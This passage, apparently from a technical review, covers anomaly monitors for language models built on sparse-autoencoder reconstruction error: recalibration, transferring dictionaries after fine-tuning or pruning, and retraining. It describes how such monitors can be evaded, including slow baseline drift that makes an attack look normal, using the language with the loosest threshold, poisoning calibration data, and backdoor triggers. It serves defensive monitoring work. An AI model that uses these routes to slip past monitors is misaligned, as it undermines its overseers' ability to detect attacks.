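
Here z_k is the dictionary's code for the average activation at version k, and z_0 and h_0 are the code and the average activation before fine-tuning. The researchers then fit regression models to predict measured misalignment from the drift. This makes the method supervised, and it uses the dictionary's features instead of its reconstruction error. None of the work discussed here charts reconstruction error on a language model's live traffic.

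### Recalibrating without hiding an attack

As a safeguard, the operator can keep a frozen set of trusted scores and limit how far the moving baseline drifts from it. In the slow-attack example, the operator could stop automatic recalibration once the baseline has moved 20 points from its original value. That would happen after about 300 batches, when the error had risen by only 30. A new language in the traffic could trigger the same stop, so someone would still have to find the cause. The trusted set also has to be clean. Helm and colleagues point out that an attacker active during the reference period can influence how the monitor judges later behaviour.

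Separate limits for each kind of traffic can prevent many false alarms. Suppose English prompts have an average error of 60 and Portuguese prompts 100. If Portuguese grows from 0% to 20% of traffic, the overall average rises from 60 to 68, although neither group has changed. A separate chart for each language would stay flat. However, each added chart can raise false alarms of its own. If 20 independent charts each raise a false alarm once in 930 readings on average, there will be one about every 47 rounds of readings. An attacker could also write in whichever language has the loosest limit.

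Operators also have to decide what to do with flagged requests when they recalibrate. Keeping them all may add attacks to the calibration data, which raises the threshold, while dropping them all lowers it by removing the highest-scoring harmless requests. If a threshold flags 1% of ordinary requests and the operator drops those before setting a new 1% threshold on the rest, the new threshold will flag about 2% of ordinary requests. Repeating this will raise the rate to about 3%. To avoid this, the operator can review a sample of the flagged requests and put the harmless ones back, weighted to also represent the harmless requests that weren't reviewed.

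New limits also need testing before they are used. Chen, Tsai and colleagues statistically test whether an updated model for their digital twins predicts recent data better than the old one before they deploy it. The test resamples readings in blocks because neighbouring readings are correlated. The operator of an anomaly detector could similarly check that new limits still catch a stored collection of jailbreaks and backdoor triggers. This could reveal that the baseline now treats a known attack as normal, but it would not show that the limits catch unknown attacks.

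Xie notes that when an alarm indicates a lasting change, the operator may have to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them. Until then, a conformal p-value of 1% may no longer correspond to a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Using an old dictionary on a new model

A model update can change the activations on identical text, so a dictionary trained on the old model may reconstruct them less accurately. Operators who use a base-model dictionary on a chat model have this problem before any update. Of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, only one has dictionaries trained on the chat version.

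Dictionaries often transfer well by one common measure, how much the model's predictions worsen when reconstructions replace its activations. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that doing this at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised the prediction loss by 0.162 on the base model but only 0.090 on the chat model. It cautions that the smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean the dictionary suits the chat model better, because the chat tasks may be less sensitive to errors.

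A dictionary's effect on prediction loss can also fail to reveal reconstruction errors that matter for safety. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that base and chat dictionaries for Gemma had similar effects on prediction loss, but the chat dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the base dictionary. A similarity of 0.86 leaves at least 26% of the direction's squared length unexplained, compared with at least 4% for 0.98.

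Dictionaries seem to transfer worst at the deepest layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this on Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Dictionaries trained on the base model and dictionaries trained on the chat model worked almost equally well on the chat model at five layers between layer 1 and layer 23. At layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary harmed the chat model's predictions much more than the chat dictionary did.

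*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similarly poor fit at the end of Qwen3 1.7B. A dictionary trained on the base model explained only 50% of the variance in the chat model's activations on 549 prompts that the chat model had refused or answered wrongly. The study doesn't report the same figure for the base model, so some of the error may have existed before chat training. Changing selected features still changed the model's behaviour in all 30 test cases, so a dictionary can have useful features even when its reconstruction error is this high.

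Compressing a model also changes its activations. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) zeroed as many as 60% of the weights in small models, then applied public dictionaries trained on the original versions. They used magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and Wanda, which also considers how strongly each weight's input is active. The table shows the results with half the weights removed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

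| Model | Unexplained variance | Feature count | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, original | 1.1% | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda | 2.4% | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude | 7.7% | 4.5 | Over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 26.7% | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda | 37.3% | 111.9 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude | 53.3% | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable after Wanda pruning. An earlier study, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), likewise found that the original dictionary was only modestly worse at reconstructing the activations of a pruned Gemma 2 2B than a dictionary trained on the pruned model.

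Even a small loss matters for an alarm, though. Pruning with Wanda more than doubled the unexplained share of variance on Gemma 3, so a threshold set on the original model could flag a large share of ordinary prompts. The feature count isn't stable either. On Gemma 2, it rose with one pruning method and fell with the other.

The Gemma 3 results also show that reconstruction error can stay low when a model is badly damaged. Wanda pruning raised Gemma 3's perplexity to more than 500 times its original value, yet the dictionary still explained 97.6% of the variance. Massive activations may be hiding some of the damage.

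### When to retrain the dictionary

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, measured how well a dictionary still reconstructs a model's activations after repeated updates to the model. They trained five successive generations of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, each only on text written by the generation before. They gave a control series the same amount of training on real text. The original dictionary's reconstruction worsened with each generation relative to the controls. On Gemma, the gap between the two series was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19.

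Some of the extra error comes from using an old dictionary, and some may arise because the new activations are harder to reconstruct. The researchers call the first part the staleness penalty:

staleness penalty = error with the old dictionary − error with the best dictionary for the new model

One analysis of the staleness penalty treats the dictionary as PCA with a fixed number of directions. Suppose the old dictionary keeps the first two of three axes, and the new model's activations have variances of 5, 2 and 4 along the three. The old dictionary drops the third axis, so its average squared error is 4. A retrained dictionary would keep the first and third axes, which would reduce the error to 2. The staleness penalty is the difference between these errors, which is also 2. Retraining would not remove the remaining error unless the new dictionary kept more directions.

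Fine-tuning the old dictionary on each generation removed most of the reconstruction gap with the controls, so the main problem was that the dictionary was out of date. On Pythia, classifiers that used only a few features still did worse than on the controls, though classifiers that used all the features did about as well. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind. An operator might therefore bring reconstruction error back down and still need to check the descriptions of individual features.

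Training a model entirely on its own output is harsher than most updates, and Gupte and colleagues trained each series only once. Their main results compare the two series, so those results don't show how much an ordinary update with real text would raise the error.

After any update, an operator should run the trusted prompts through the new model and reset the averages, spreads and threshold. This requires no training, and it may be enough if the error has risen only slightly and the detector still catches stored attacks. If the error has risen a lot, briefly fine-tuning the dictionary on trusted prompts would show how much of the increase comes from the dictionary being out of date. There is no established cutoff for retraining, because none of these transfer studies measured anomaly detection before and after an update.

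Google DeepMind also adapts its own dictionaries by fine-tuning them. *Gemma Scope* suggested this to reduce error on chat models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base dictionaries on the chat models' own responses, which they report speeds up training. The prompts came partly from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which probably includes jailbreak attempts.

The choice of fine-tuning prompts matters more for a detector than for interpretability. Fine-tuning the dictionary on unreviewed traffic could train it to reconstruct an attack, much as a moving baseline can shift until an attack looks normal. Trusted prompts are safer, even if the model update introduced a backdoor, as long as none of them contains the trigger.
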